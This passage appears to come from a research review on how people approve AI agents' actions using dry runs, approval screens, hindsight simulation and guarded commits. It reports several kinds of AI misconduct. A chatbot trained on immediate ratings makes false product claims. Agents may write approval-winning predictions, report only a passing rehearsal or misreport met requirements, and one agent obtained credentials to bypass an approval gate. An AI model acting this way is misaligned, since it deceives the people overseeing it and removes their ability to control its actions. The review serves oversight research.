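- The fourth contained the same facts as the log but highlighted the relevant steps. Above the buttons, it stated the consequence: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left the approver to decide whether that broke the user's rule.

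The last two columns follow from the pooled approval rates.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median time | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

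With more information, people became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones (measured by $d'$) and also stricter (measured by $c$). The increase in strictness reduced unsafe approvals more than the improvement in $d'$ did. If only $c$ had changed between the first interface and the last, the unsafe approval rate would have fallen from 55% to 33%, but the legitimate approval rate would have dropped to 79%. The higher $d'$ lowered the unsafe approval rate further, to 24%, and raised the legitimate approval rate to 86%.

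The rise in $d'$ is also less certain than the fall in $c$. If every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 1.1 for the rise in $d'$, and from about 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in $c$. The real intervals are probably wider, because each person made 12 decisions.

Becoming stricter made sense in this study because half the requests were harmful. Far fewer would be harmful in ordinary use. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, approvers with the consequence statement would stop about 15 more harmful actions than approvers with the bare prompt. They would also reject about 55 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. The rates might not hold, though, because people facing hundreds of such screens may stop reading them. Participants rated the workload of the two fuller interfaces at about 43 or 44 out of 100,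 compared with 27 for the bare prompt.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The log and the consequence statement contained the same facts, and the comparison between them is much less conclusive. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. Approvals of legitimate requests fell by an estimated 1.7 points, also with a wide interval. People decided about five seconds faster with the statement. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface.

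The consequence statement resembles a dry run because it predicts what an action will do before it happens. But the software inferred the prediction from a log of earlier steps instead of rehearsing the action, so the statement added no facts beyond those in the log. Moving from the bare prompt to a fuller interface did give people new facts, but it also gave them the user's instructions and the agent's history, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the consequence. Hossain and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned people to the interfaces at random.

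Every statement the participants saw was correct, but in a separate test, the software that produces the statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If approvers refused 75.8% of the harmful actions it detected, as they did in the experiment, and none of those it missed, they would still catch about 68% of all harmful actions. That is much better than the 45% for the bare prompt, but no better than the 67.5% for the full log. It is unknown how many of the missed harms people would catch, and Hossain and colleagues say the next study should test this with deliberately wrong statements.

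### Reading the record of a finished run

An approver who wants more than a summary of a dry run has to read a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people check such records. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which can search the web and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

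In the first study, participants used the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People reviewed different tasks with each summary, which may explain some of the difference. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants in He and colleagues' study similarly trusted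 plans that read well.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and compared it with Magentic-UI's ordinary record. Each participant used each interface to judge two correct and two wrong answers. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Overall accuracy was higher with the new interface (77% versus 73%) only because participants rejected no correct answers with it, compared with two with the old one.

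With the new interface, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when people missed an error, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With only 11 missed errors per interface, the size of this increase is very uncertain. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since people using the new interface were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they caught one.

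The new interface showed the agent's account of its work. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement. An approver faces the same situation when a dry run shows no problems but has missed a harm. In this small sample, the ticks didn't reduce the number of errors people caught, but they may have made people more confident when they missed one. The agent had already finished, though, so participants were checking an answer and had no harmful action to prevent.

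Running more checks doesn't necessarily help people catch defects in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They also sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though they caught far more defects on some tasks than on others.

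### The missing experiment

People like to see what an agent is about to do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used the agent OpenClaw for five tasks, including emailing a professor. For the email, they rated their wish to approve the action first at 4.65 out of 5 on average. The students often regretted actions the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. But the researchers didn't vary whether students saw a preview, so the study can't show whether previews improve decisions.

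A preview may also make people less careful. *ShellVis* (2026) describes a tool that runs shell scripts in a sandbox and shows what they do to the user's files. Every participant gave it the top rating for helpfulness. One said they were normally very cautious because deletions are hard to undo, but now felt comfortable "just wildly trying things". That attitude is harmless inside the sandbox, but could cause harm if it carried over to approving the real command. The study collected participants' opinions of the tool, but didn't test whether they could recognise a harmful script.

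Wu and colleagues compared decisions made with and without a dry run, but their approvers were language models. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm was 17.6% without the report of observed effects and 7.8% with it. Their main approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks without the report and 1.0% with it.

They then repeated the comparison with a weaker model as the approver. The report again greatly reduced the share of harmless commands the approver blocked, from 53.9% to 4.9%. But the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. That is only eight more tasks out of 102, so it could be due to chance. If the increase is real, the report made the weak approver worse at stopping harm, even though it had made the strong one better. A person who has already answered 50 prompts may be closer to the weak approver.

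## Do people judge an AI better when shown simulated consequences?

Other experiments have had people, or language models standing in for them, judge an AI after seeing where its behaviour leads. He and Lim argue that agents should show users several simulated futures before every important decision. An agent planning a trip considers many possible actions and where each might lead, but the user sees only the one it proposes and has to imagine the rest. People are bad at this when one choice affects many later ones.

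In the flight example, paying $50 more avoids a 30% risk of delay. If a delay means missing the second flight, the extra $50 is worth paying for anyone who would lose more than about $167 by missing it (50 divided by 0.30). But if the real risk is only 10%, the threshold is $500, and the simulation would lead some users to pay more than avoiding the delay is worth to them.

He and Lim didn't test whether seeing simulated futures helps users decide better, and they concede several other limits. Looking further ahead reveals later effects but makes the prediction less certain. Showing more futures allows comparison but can overwhelm the user, and near-identical futures add nothing, so something has to select the ones worth showing. Pochampally and colleagues add that when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, an agent may be unable to preview the later steps without running the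 earlier ones speculatively.

### Judging before and after the outcome

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. People usually rate the answers as soon as a conversation ends, before anyone knows how the advice worked out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that rating answers this early rewards a model for making people too optimistic.

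In one test conversation, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. The shop's chatbot has information showing that option B, at $1,475, can play them, but the listing for option C, at $953, doesn't specify whether it can. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that all the options can play 3D films, so the customer chooses C. A customer who rates the chatbot at this point will probably be very happy with it.

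Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two quantities. Let $s$ be the true state of the world when the conversation ends, such as which televisions play 3D films, and let $z$ be the customer's state of mind. $EU(s,z)$ is how well things can be expected to go for a customer in state of mind $z$ if the world is in state $s$. The foresight value averages this over the customer's own beliefs, $b$:

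$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[EU(s,z)].$$

The hindsight value averages it over the estimate of a world model, $P^W$, which has its own information, $z^W$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\,[EU(s,z)].$$

In both formulas, the conversation can affect what the customer buys. In the first formula only, it can also affect the estimate of how the purchase will turn out, because the chatbot's claims shape the customer's beliefs.

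Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scores 0. In the television example, a customer who believes the false claim expects a score of 1 from buying C. If a world model estimates a 20% chance that C plays 3D films, the hindsight value of buying C is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, while the value of buying B is about 0.93. Ratings based on hindsight would therefore favour a chatbot that recommends B.

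Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), puts this into practice in four steps:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A world model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the required feature.
3. A rater sees the result and judges the chatbot's service.
4. Training makes the chatbot produce more of the behaviour that got good ratings.

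The simulation can help even if it is often wrong. Suppose it reports the opposite of the true outcome with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the chatbot said. Honest advice that leads to a good purchase then gets a good report with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and a false claim that leads to a bad purchase gets one with probability $\varepsilon$. The advantage of honesty is

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon,$$

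which is positive as long as the simulation is right more than half the time. With an error rate of 20%, honest advice still gets a good report 80% of the time and the false claim 20%. Training averages over thousands of ratings, so even a noisy advantage adds up.

An approver deciding whether to drop a table sees only one simulated outcome, so they have no such average to rely on. If the simulation is wrong one time in five, it may be wrong this time, even though it is independent of the agent. RLHS shows how to remove an AI's incentive to mislead its judges, but removing that incentive doesn't ensure that they get an accurate forecast.

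A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues calculate that if each step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the steps left out of a simulation that runs $N$ steps past the conversation can make up at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference in value. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, that is 31% for ten steps and 0.5% for fifty. This limit doesn't include errors within the simulation, which tend to accumulate over more steps. It also assumes that later harms matter less, which may not be true if, for example, a migration breaks the year-end accounts.

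### Who saw the simulated outcomes

In the main experiments, no person saw the simulated outcomes. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the rater and the world model. For each of three settings (a shop, restaurant recommendations and course advice), Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 pairwise comparisons of conversations. They used these comparisons to train two smaller chatbots. In the partial hindsight version, the rater learned only limited information about the result, such as whether the chosen product met the requirement.

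These are the results in the shop for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings but led most customers to buy something unsuitable. Simulated outcomes largely fixed this, and the smaller simulator did almost as well as the large one, though it was less accurate. The same pattern appeared in the restaurant and course settings. But the shop is a favourable case, because a single fact about the product largely decides whether a purchase works out. The effects of an agent's actions on a company's systems are much more open-ended.

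To check whether the language model was a fair substitute for people, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of conversations. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as the model. With only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence.

In the main human study, 200 people each went through one of ten shopping scenarios, half with a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on simulated hindsight. They asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

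| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two rows of ratings are this study's closest evidence on whether seeing consequences makes people better judges. People were much better at telling the harmful chatbot from the helpful one after they learned the outcome. Before that, they rated the two almost equally; afterwards, they rated the helpful one about 0.8 standard deviations higher. But they learned the true outcome after they had bought the product, whereas an approver would see a predicted outcome before deciding.

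Simulated outcomes can mislead when they are incomplete. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Option A cost $950 and option B cost $770. Both had adjustable racks, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only A did, and the customer bought A. Hindsight would have shown that A had the racks but not that B was cheaper, so the purchase would have looked like a success. Liang and colleagues warn that partial hindsight may therefore still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. Even if a chatbot can't make a simulation give a false result, the simulation may still omit information, and training can favour behaviour that exploits the omission.

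### When an agent writes its own rehearsal

The argument for hindsight simulation depends on a condition that is easy to break. Let $a$ be the action under review, $m$ everything the AI writes about it, and $o$ the simulated outcome. The condition is that

$$P(o \mid a, m) = P(o \mid a).$$

The simulated outcome should depend on the action but not on the AI's description of it. To achieve this, Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

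The condition fails when the agent writes its own dry run. If an agent wrongly believes that a table is unused, it will predict that dropping the table affects nothing else, and the approver will see the same mistake in both the proposal and the predicted result. The approver is still judging by foresight, because their beliefs about the outcome come from the AI they are judging. If the agent was rewarded for approvals in training, it may also have learned to write predictions that get approved. He and Lim's proposal has this weakness, since the agent would generate the futures and present them to the user.

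A dry run can be only partly independent of the agent. In the Neon example, the database determined what happened on the test branch, but the agent wrote the report that the user read. Software outside the agent could also write the report. In the approval interface that Hossain and colleagues tested, a separate program records the agent's actual calls and their effects. It never uses the agent's own account, so the agent can't get past the check by misdescribing its actions. The check can still miss violations, however. It detected 69 of 80 that depended on earlier steps, and that number fell to 60 against attacks designed to evade it and to 51 when part of the record was missing.

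Two models can also be independent in this sense and still make the same mistakes. The smaller simulator in the RLHS experiment was the chatbot's own underlying model. It worked because independence here depends on what the simulator reads, so a copy of the same model can qualify. But if a coding agent wrongly assumes that deleting a storage volume affects only staging, a copy of its model may well assume the same without reading the proposal.

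Selective reporting can also break the condition, even if every result is genuine. For example, an agent might retry until a rehearsal passes and report only that rehearsal.

### Choosing which behaviour to show

Nobody can watch thousands of hours of simulated driving before deciding whether to trust a self-driving car. Researchers have therefore developed policy summaries, which are short selections from an AI's simulated behaviour.

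Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, chose moments in which the AI's next action mattered most. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the AI's own estimate of its future reward if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The importance of a situation is the difference between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

A program ran 50 games of Pac-Man and picked five short clips around the most important moments as highlights. Forty people then watched clips of two AI players with different amounts of training and chose one to play for them, earning ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high with the highlights as with clips from the start of a game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. For example, a twelvefold increase in the odds would raise a success rate of 50% to 92%.

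Clips from the start of a game were most misleading when the two players differed most in skill. Amir and Amir think this was because the best player took more risks early on and so looked reckless. An approver who watches the first minutes of a long rehearsal could make a similar mistake.

People weren't reliably more confident when they were more accurate. For one pair of players, people chose correctly more often after watching highlights than after watching random clips, but they were equally confident with both. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers didn't know what the clips had left out.

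The highlights also depend on the AI's own estimates, so they don't fully meet the independence condition. Amir and Amir note that a poor player may not recognise which situations matter. A coding agent that doesn't know a table supplies data to the billing system would give little importance to dropping it, so its highlights could omit the most dangerous step.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) tested how people react when a summary of an AI's behavior contains an error or a gap. They showed 72 people how an AI played Pong in situations where one particular move was essential. Trust fell sharply when people saw the AI make a wrong move, but not significantly when the summary left out an essential situation, an omission meant to signal that the AI hadn't learned to treat that situation as important. With only about 12 people in each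 group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result fits the worry about clean dry runs, which is that people respond to a harm they see but overlook one that the dry run should have shown.

In the second experiment, 60 people judged two driving programs, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. Some people watched a minute of ordinary driving, some saw random moments, and some saw ten critical moments. Only the people who saw critical moments were significantly more willing to take control from the worse program than from the better one. They were also less willing overall to take control from either, so the critical moments improved discrimination but also made people more lenient. The minute of ordinary driving, which is closest to a plain dry run, didn't produce a significant difference.

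Summaries that describe each AI well can still be poor for comparing them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two AIs may behave alike in the moments chosen to summarize each one, even if one is far more capable. An approver comparing two migration plans would learn more from seeing where their results differ.

Summaries of AI teams can also mislead because each member's most likely behaviour may not add up to the team's most likely behaviour, according to *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025). Suppose two robots both go left 20% of the time, only the first goes left 40% of the time, and only the second goes left the other 40%, with the other robot going right in each case. Each robot goes left 60% of the time, so separate summaries would show both going left, although they split up 80% of the time. The same could happen if several agents work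 on one database and each shows its own dry run.

### Rating behaviour that hasn't happened

A summary can show only what an AI did in its simulated runs. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead generate behaviour in order to learn what a person thinks of it. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then searches for a sequence of situations and actions, $\tau$, that maximises

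$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J$ measures how useful a rating of the sequence would be, $p$ measures how realistic the sequence is, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The sequences may make no sense to the person rating them if $\lambda$ is too low, and they are all routine if it is too high.

ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, which search respectively for behaviour whose predicted rating is uncertain, behaviour predicted to be good, behaviour predicted to be bad, and behaviour unlike anything rated so far. The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the system learns to predict the labels. Asking about behaviour predicted to be good lets the person correct the system when it has learned to rate the wrong thing highly.

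In a simple navigation task, the system learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. Agents trained with the older methods failed 75% of the time. But the raters were programs that always applied the correct rule, so the experiment didn't test how well people judge hypothetical behaviour.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), real people spent 160 hours safely exploring a 3D environment, which provided the data for a simulator, and 10 hours rating behaviour in that simulator. The resulting agent learned to collect objects with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe incidents during training than an agent trained by a standard method. People's ratings of simulated behaviour were therefore good enough to train a competent agent, but the study compared training methods and didn't measure how accurate individual judgements were.

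Searching for a revealing dry run is more useful than repeating a typical one. If a migration loses data only when it coincides with a backup, one dry run during a backup is more useful than dozens at random times. But dry runs chosen to expose a danger can't show how common that danger is. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely the situations in a summary are, so that they don't give a striking event too much or too little weight.

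### New studies of previews

Two recent studies let people see simulated results in more realistic tasks. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built a system that replays a programmer's recorded session with a different coding agent, while a language model imitates the programmer's replies. Sixteen people predicted how three agents would rank on work the participants had done themselves. They then read replays of up to three turns per agent, without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

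Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the new rankings were any better. If the second ranking were unrelated to the first, about 13 of the 16 people would change their ranking by chance, and about 11 their first choice. The replays clearly mattered to people, but they may have corrected poor guesses or replaced them with hasty conclusions. Twelve participants concluded that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their work. They may be right, but three turns are unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

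*Foresee* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied previews for people carrying out a task themselves. The system generates images and videos of a step's outcome, including what happens if the person does it wrong. A study of 24 people compared it with ordinary instructions shown in augmented reality and with instructions plus generated video. In digital painting, people using the previews completed more steps correctly than those with ordinary instructions, and scored higher on a later quiz than those with video. These results were exploratory and came from one of three tasks.

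Interviews showed that some participants made their work match the picture in the preview without understanding what it would let them do later. For example, a sun painted on the background layer looks the same as one on its own layer, but is harder to move. People who approve an agent's actions could have the same problem. A preview of a migration can show a correct new table without showing that next month's billing job still needs the old one.

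## Which ways of showing a dry run help the approver?

An approval screen could warn that the dry run left out next month's billing job. Designers can change many other things about how a dry run appears, and they can use the formula for the share of harms caught to estimate roughly how much each change would help. If the dry run reveals a share $s$ of harms, and approvers notice a share $q$ of those and catch a share $r$ of the rest, they catch $sq + (1-s)r$ in total. Raising $q$ by one percentage point adds $s$ points to the total, raising $r$ by one point adds $1-s$, and raising $s$ by one point adds $q-r$.

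Suppose a dry run reveals 60% of harms ($s$), but its report is so thin that approvers notice only half of those ($q$). They catch 30% of the harms it doesn't reveal ($r$). Raising $q$ by one percentage point then raises the share of all harms caught by 0.6 points. The same increase in $r$ adds 0.4 points, and in $s$ only 0.2. A more realistic test copy therefore helps little until approvers can see what it reveals.

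### Judging before seeing the result

Approvers who record their judgement before they see the result have to read the proposal without knowing whether it passed. This should raise $r$.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a similar idea with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some people worked without the AI, and some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after deciding alone, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button, and those who had decided alone could then revise their answer. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions.

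| What people saw | Right ingredient removed, all meals | Right ingredient removed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion after an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

A wrong suggestion is like a clean dry run of a harmful action. On meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people caught 49% of the errors by themselves but only 8% when they saw the suggestion immediately. The obstacles recovered a little under half of that loss. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people with an obstacle did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67%, compared with 72%). The three obstacles gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

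People rated the designs with obstacles as more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to perform when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction might therefore remove the step that protects users from the AI's mistakes.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on their judgements.

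*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on plans written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In five writing tasks, 214 people saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Everyone first rated whether the work was ready to use. One group then had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

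People accepted flawed work least often after the question about assumptions and most often after the what-if question. Only the difference between those two groups was statistically significant, so neither question was clearly better than no question. But in an adjusted analysis in the same paper, the odds of correct feedback were less than half as high after the assumptions question as with no question. In that analysis, people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results. Mistakes may have been coded as successes, in which case the analysis would favour the assumptions question.

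For a migration, the question could be as short as "Should this change delete anything?" If the approver answers no and the dry run then shows a deletion, the screen can highlight the contradiction, which should raise $q$ as well as $r$. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Making a harm easy to check

Whether approvers notice a harm in a dry run depends partly on how hard it is to find. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) studied this in five experiments, in which 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit, usually with 80% accuracy. Some people also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

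In small mazes, highlighting the route didn't change how often people accepted wrong suggestions, probably because they could easily solve the maze themselves. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the route was highlighted. Writing the same route out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, although with so few people the true rate could be well above zero.

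Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking against its expected benefit. They also found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check that always leads to the right answer raises expected pay by 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower rate.

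The same reasoning applies to a clean dry run. In the earlier example, a clean result lowered the risk of harm from 5% to 2.2%. If a further check is still as likely to catch any harm, its expected benefit also falls by more than half. A check that was barely worth two minutes before the dry run is worth less than one minute after it. To keep approvers checking, the screen has to make the check that much easier.

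A mark beside the one deleted table probably helps an approver more than a list of 200 changed files. Hossain and colleagues' consequence statement works similarly, though its advantage over a full log was uncertain. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which breaking a data analysis into goals and assumptions that users could edit helped them check it.

In the maze experiments, the evidence of every error was on the screen, so they show how to raise $q$ but give no evidence about $r$. Marking can lower $r$, because an approver may read only the marked lines, as the code reviewers concentrated on the places an AI review had flagged. Software that marks deletions but not format changes could draw attention away from the format change that breaks the billing job.

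### Looking for reasons to refuse

Approvers can also look for harms that the dry run missed by asking why their first impression might be wrong. Psychologists call this considering the opposite. In an experiment in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who saw a high anchor put their chance of using a supplier again at 73.5%. Those who also considered the opposite put it at 68.2%. The technique also slightly lowered their ratings of the supplier's cost, but had no detectable effect on their ratings of its service. The significant results come from one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the expected direction. They would narrowly miss the usual threshold with two-sided tests.

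*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that the technique may work because people split the difference between two opposite conclusions, or because they feel less certain. Either effect would make an approver more doubtful about harmless migrations as well as harmful ones, which changes the cut-off $c$ but not $d'$. To improve $d'$, the search has to find something specific, such as the name of a program that still needs the table.

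A premortem is a more elaborate version, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed completely and each member writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who devised it, allows about an hour for it, according to *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout from the US National Weather Service.

In *The premortem*, Collins calls the research on premortems thin. The best-known figure comes from a 1989 study in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Klein later wrote that this method improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but the study counted the reasons without judging their quality. In a 2010 experiment, 178 students evaluated a plan for a flu lockdown. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks did.

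Lower confidence in a plan is an improvement only if the plan deserves less confidence. In the most relevant study that Collins describes, Gallop and Bischoff in 2016 had 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, look for risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Expert judges, who didn't know which method each team had used, found that the premortem teams identified more creative and plausible risks than the brainstorming teams. The premortem teams also named more of the serious risks that people had missed in the real project. But there were only about 20 teams, and each had 45 minutes.

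*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) tested premortems with teams drawn from 52 army cadets, who planned and carried out six short field exercises. The teams committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem, with no extra planning time. In a second experiment, 72 people produced about as many reasons and solutions with a premortem as by imagining the worst case. In a third, with 82 people, the premortem produced more reasons.

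People don't seem to need a team to do a premortem. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) found no difference in confidence between students who did one alone and those who did one in a group, though only 43 students took part.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), the largest study, is less encouraging. In three preregistered experiments and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem lowered their confidence, but it also led them to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, and an approver who likewise blamed an imagined failure on bad luck would have no reason to open the script.

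None of these experiments involved approving an agent's action. The what-if question that Ghosh and colleagues tested is probably the closest equivalent on an approval screen, and people who answered it accepted flawed work more often than any other group. An hour-long premortem may be reasonable before a company moves its whole database, but it is impractical for each of 50 approval prompts.

### Showing what the dry run left out

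A list of what the dry run didn't test could show approvers where to look. Suppose half of all harmful migrations damage the database, where the dry run reveals 90% of harms, and the other half damage other programs, where it reveals 30%. The overall detection rate is 60%, as in the earlier example. Out of 500 harmful migrations, the dry run misses 200: 25 that damage the database and 175 that damage other programs. An approver with two minutes should therefore spend them checking the other programs, but can't learn that from the word "Success".

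Other details help the approver estimate the risk more accurately. A clean result is less reassuring if the agent needed three attempts to get it, so the screen should include the failed attempts. Several runs are worth showing if they were done under conditions that could change the result, such as one during a backup and one without. The screen should also list known differences from production, such as the age of the test copy, so the approver can tell which results to doubt.

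The evidence for all this is very limited. In one design that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the explanation came with the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure, but people did no better than with the explanation alone. A percentage may not help because it doesn't tell people what to check, whereas a list of untested programs would. But no published experiment seems to have compared approvers who saw a dry run's coverage, its failed attempts or its differences from production with approvers who didn't.

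Reading a list of gaps also takes attention. Research that Hossain and colleagues cite found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. A warning that appears on every screen will soon look like boilerplate too, so the list should probably include only gaps that matter for the change being reviewed. Hossain and colleagues also recommend treating missing evidence as a separate result. When its records are incomplete, their software returns "unknown" rather than "allowed" and can block the action.

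### Tying the approval to what the approver saw

A dry run may go out of date after the approver reads it but before the agent acts. Checking for changes just before the action keeps this delay from lowering the detection rate.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a system that stores each approval as a record and checks it before the action. The record includes the evidence the approver saw, the version of the company's approval rules, and a hash of the exact file to be used. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A separate program, called the adapter, holds the password or token that the action requires. It goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

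- The agent's actual sequence of steps included the required approval.
- The approver decided under the rules and past records that the system fixed at the start.
- The file is exactly the one approved, including any edits the approver made.
- If the system reused an earlier approval, the new case matches the old one.

If the agent changes one line of a migration after approval, the hash no longer matches and the adapter blocks the action. The system can then ask a person again.

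Reusing approvals could reduce the number of prompts, but an approval can be reused only if the rules are the same, the evidence matches exactly after the software removes irrelevant formatting differences, and the original approver still has the authority to decide. When nothing matches, a person still reviews every case.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the idea on 271,035 records of past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. They also planted faults, such as a missing approval step, in artificial workflows, and their checker rejected every type of fault. They didn't compare the design with an approval system in use, so their results don't show how many harmful actions the design would prevent.

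The design fails if the agent can get the password or token some other way, as the PocketOS agent did. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the agent can access the user's own credentials. The design also doesn't freeze the live database. Like Prisma's marker, the hash stays the same even if the number of accounts a script would delete jumps after the dry run.

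For a migration, the approval could also cover the number of rows to be deleted. The database would recount them in the same transaction as the deletion, and cancel the deletion if the number had changed. But an approval tied to every detail of a busy database would expire within seconds, and constant repeat requests would tire the approver. It is better to tie the approval to a few facts that would change the decision.

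### Two screens for one migration

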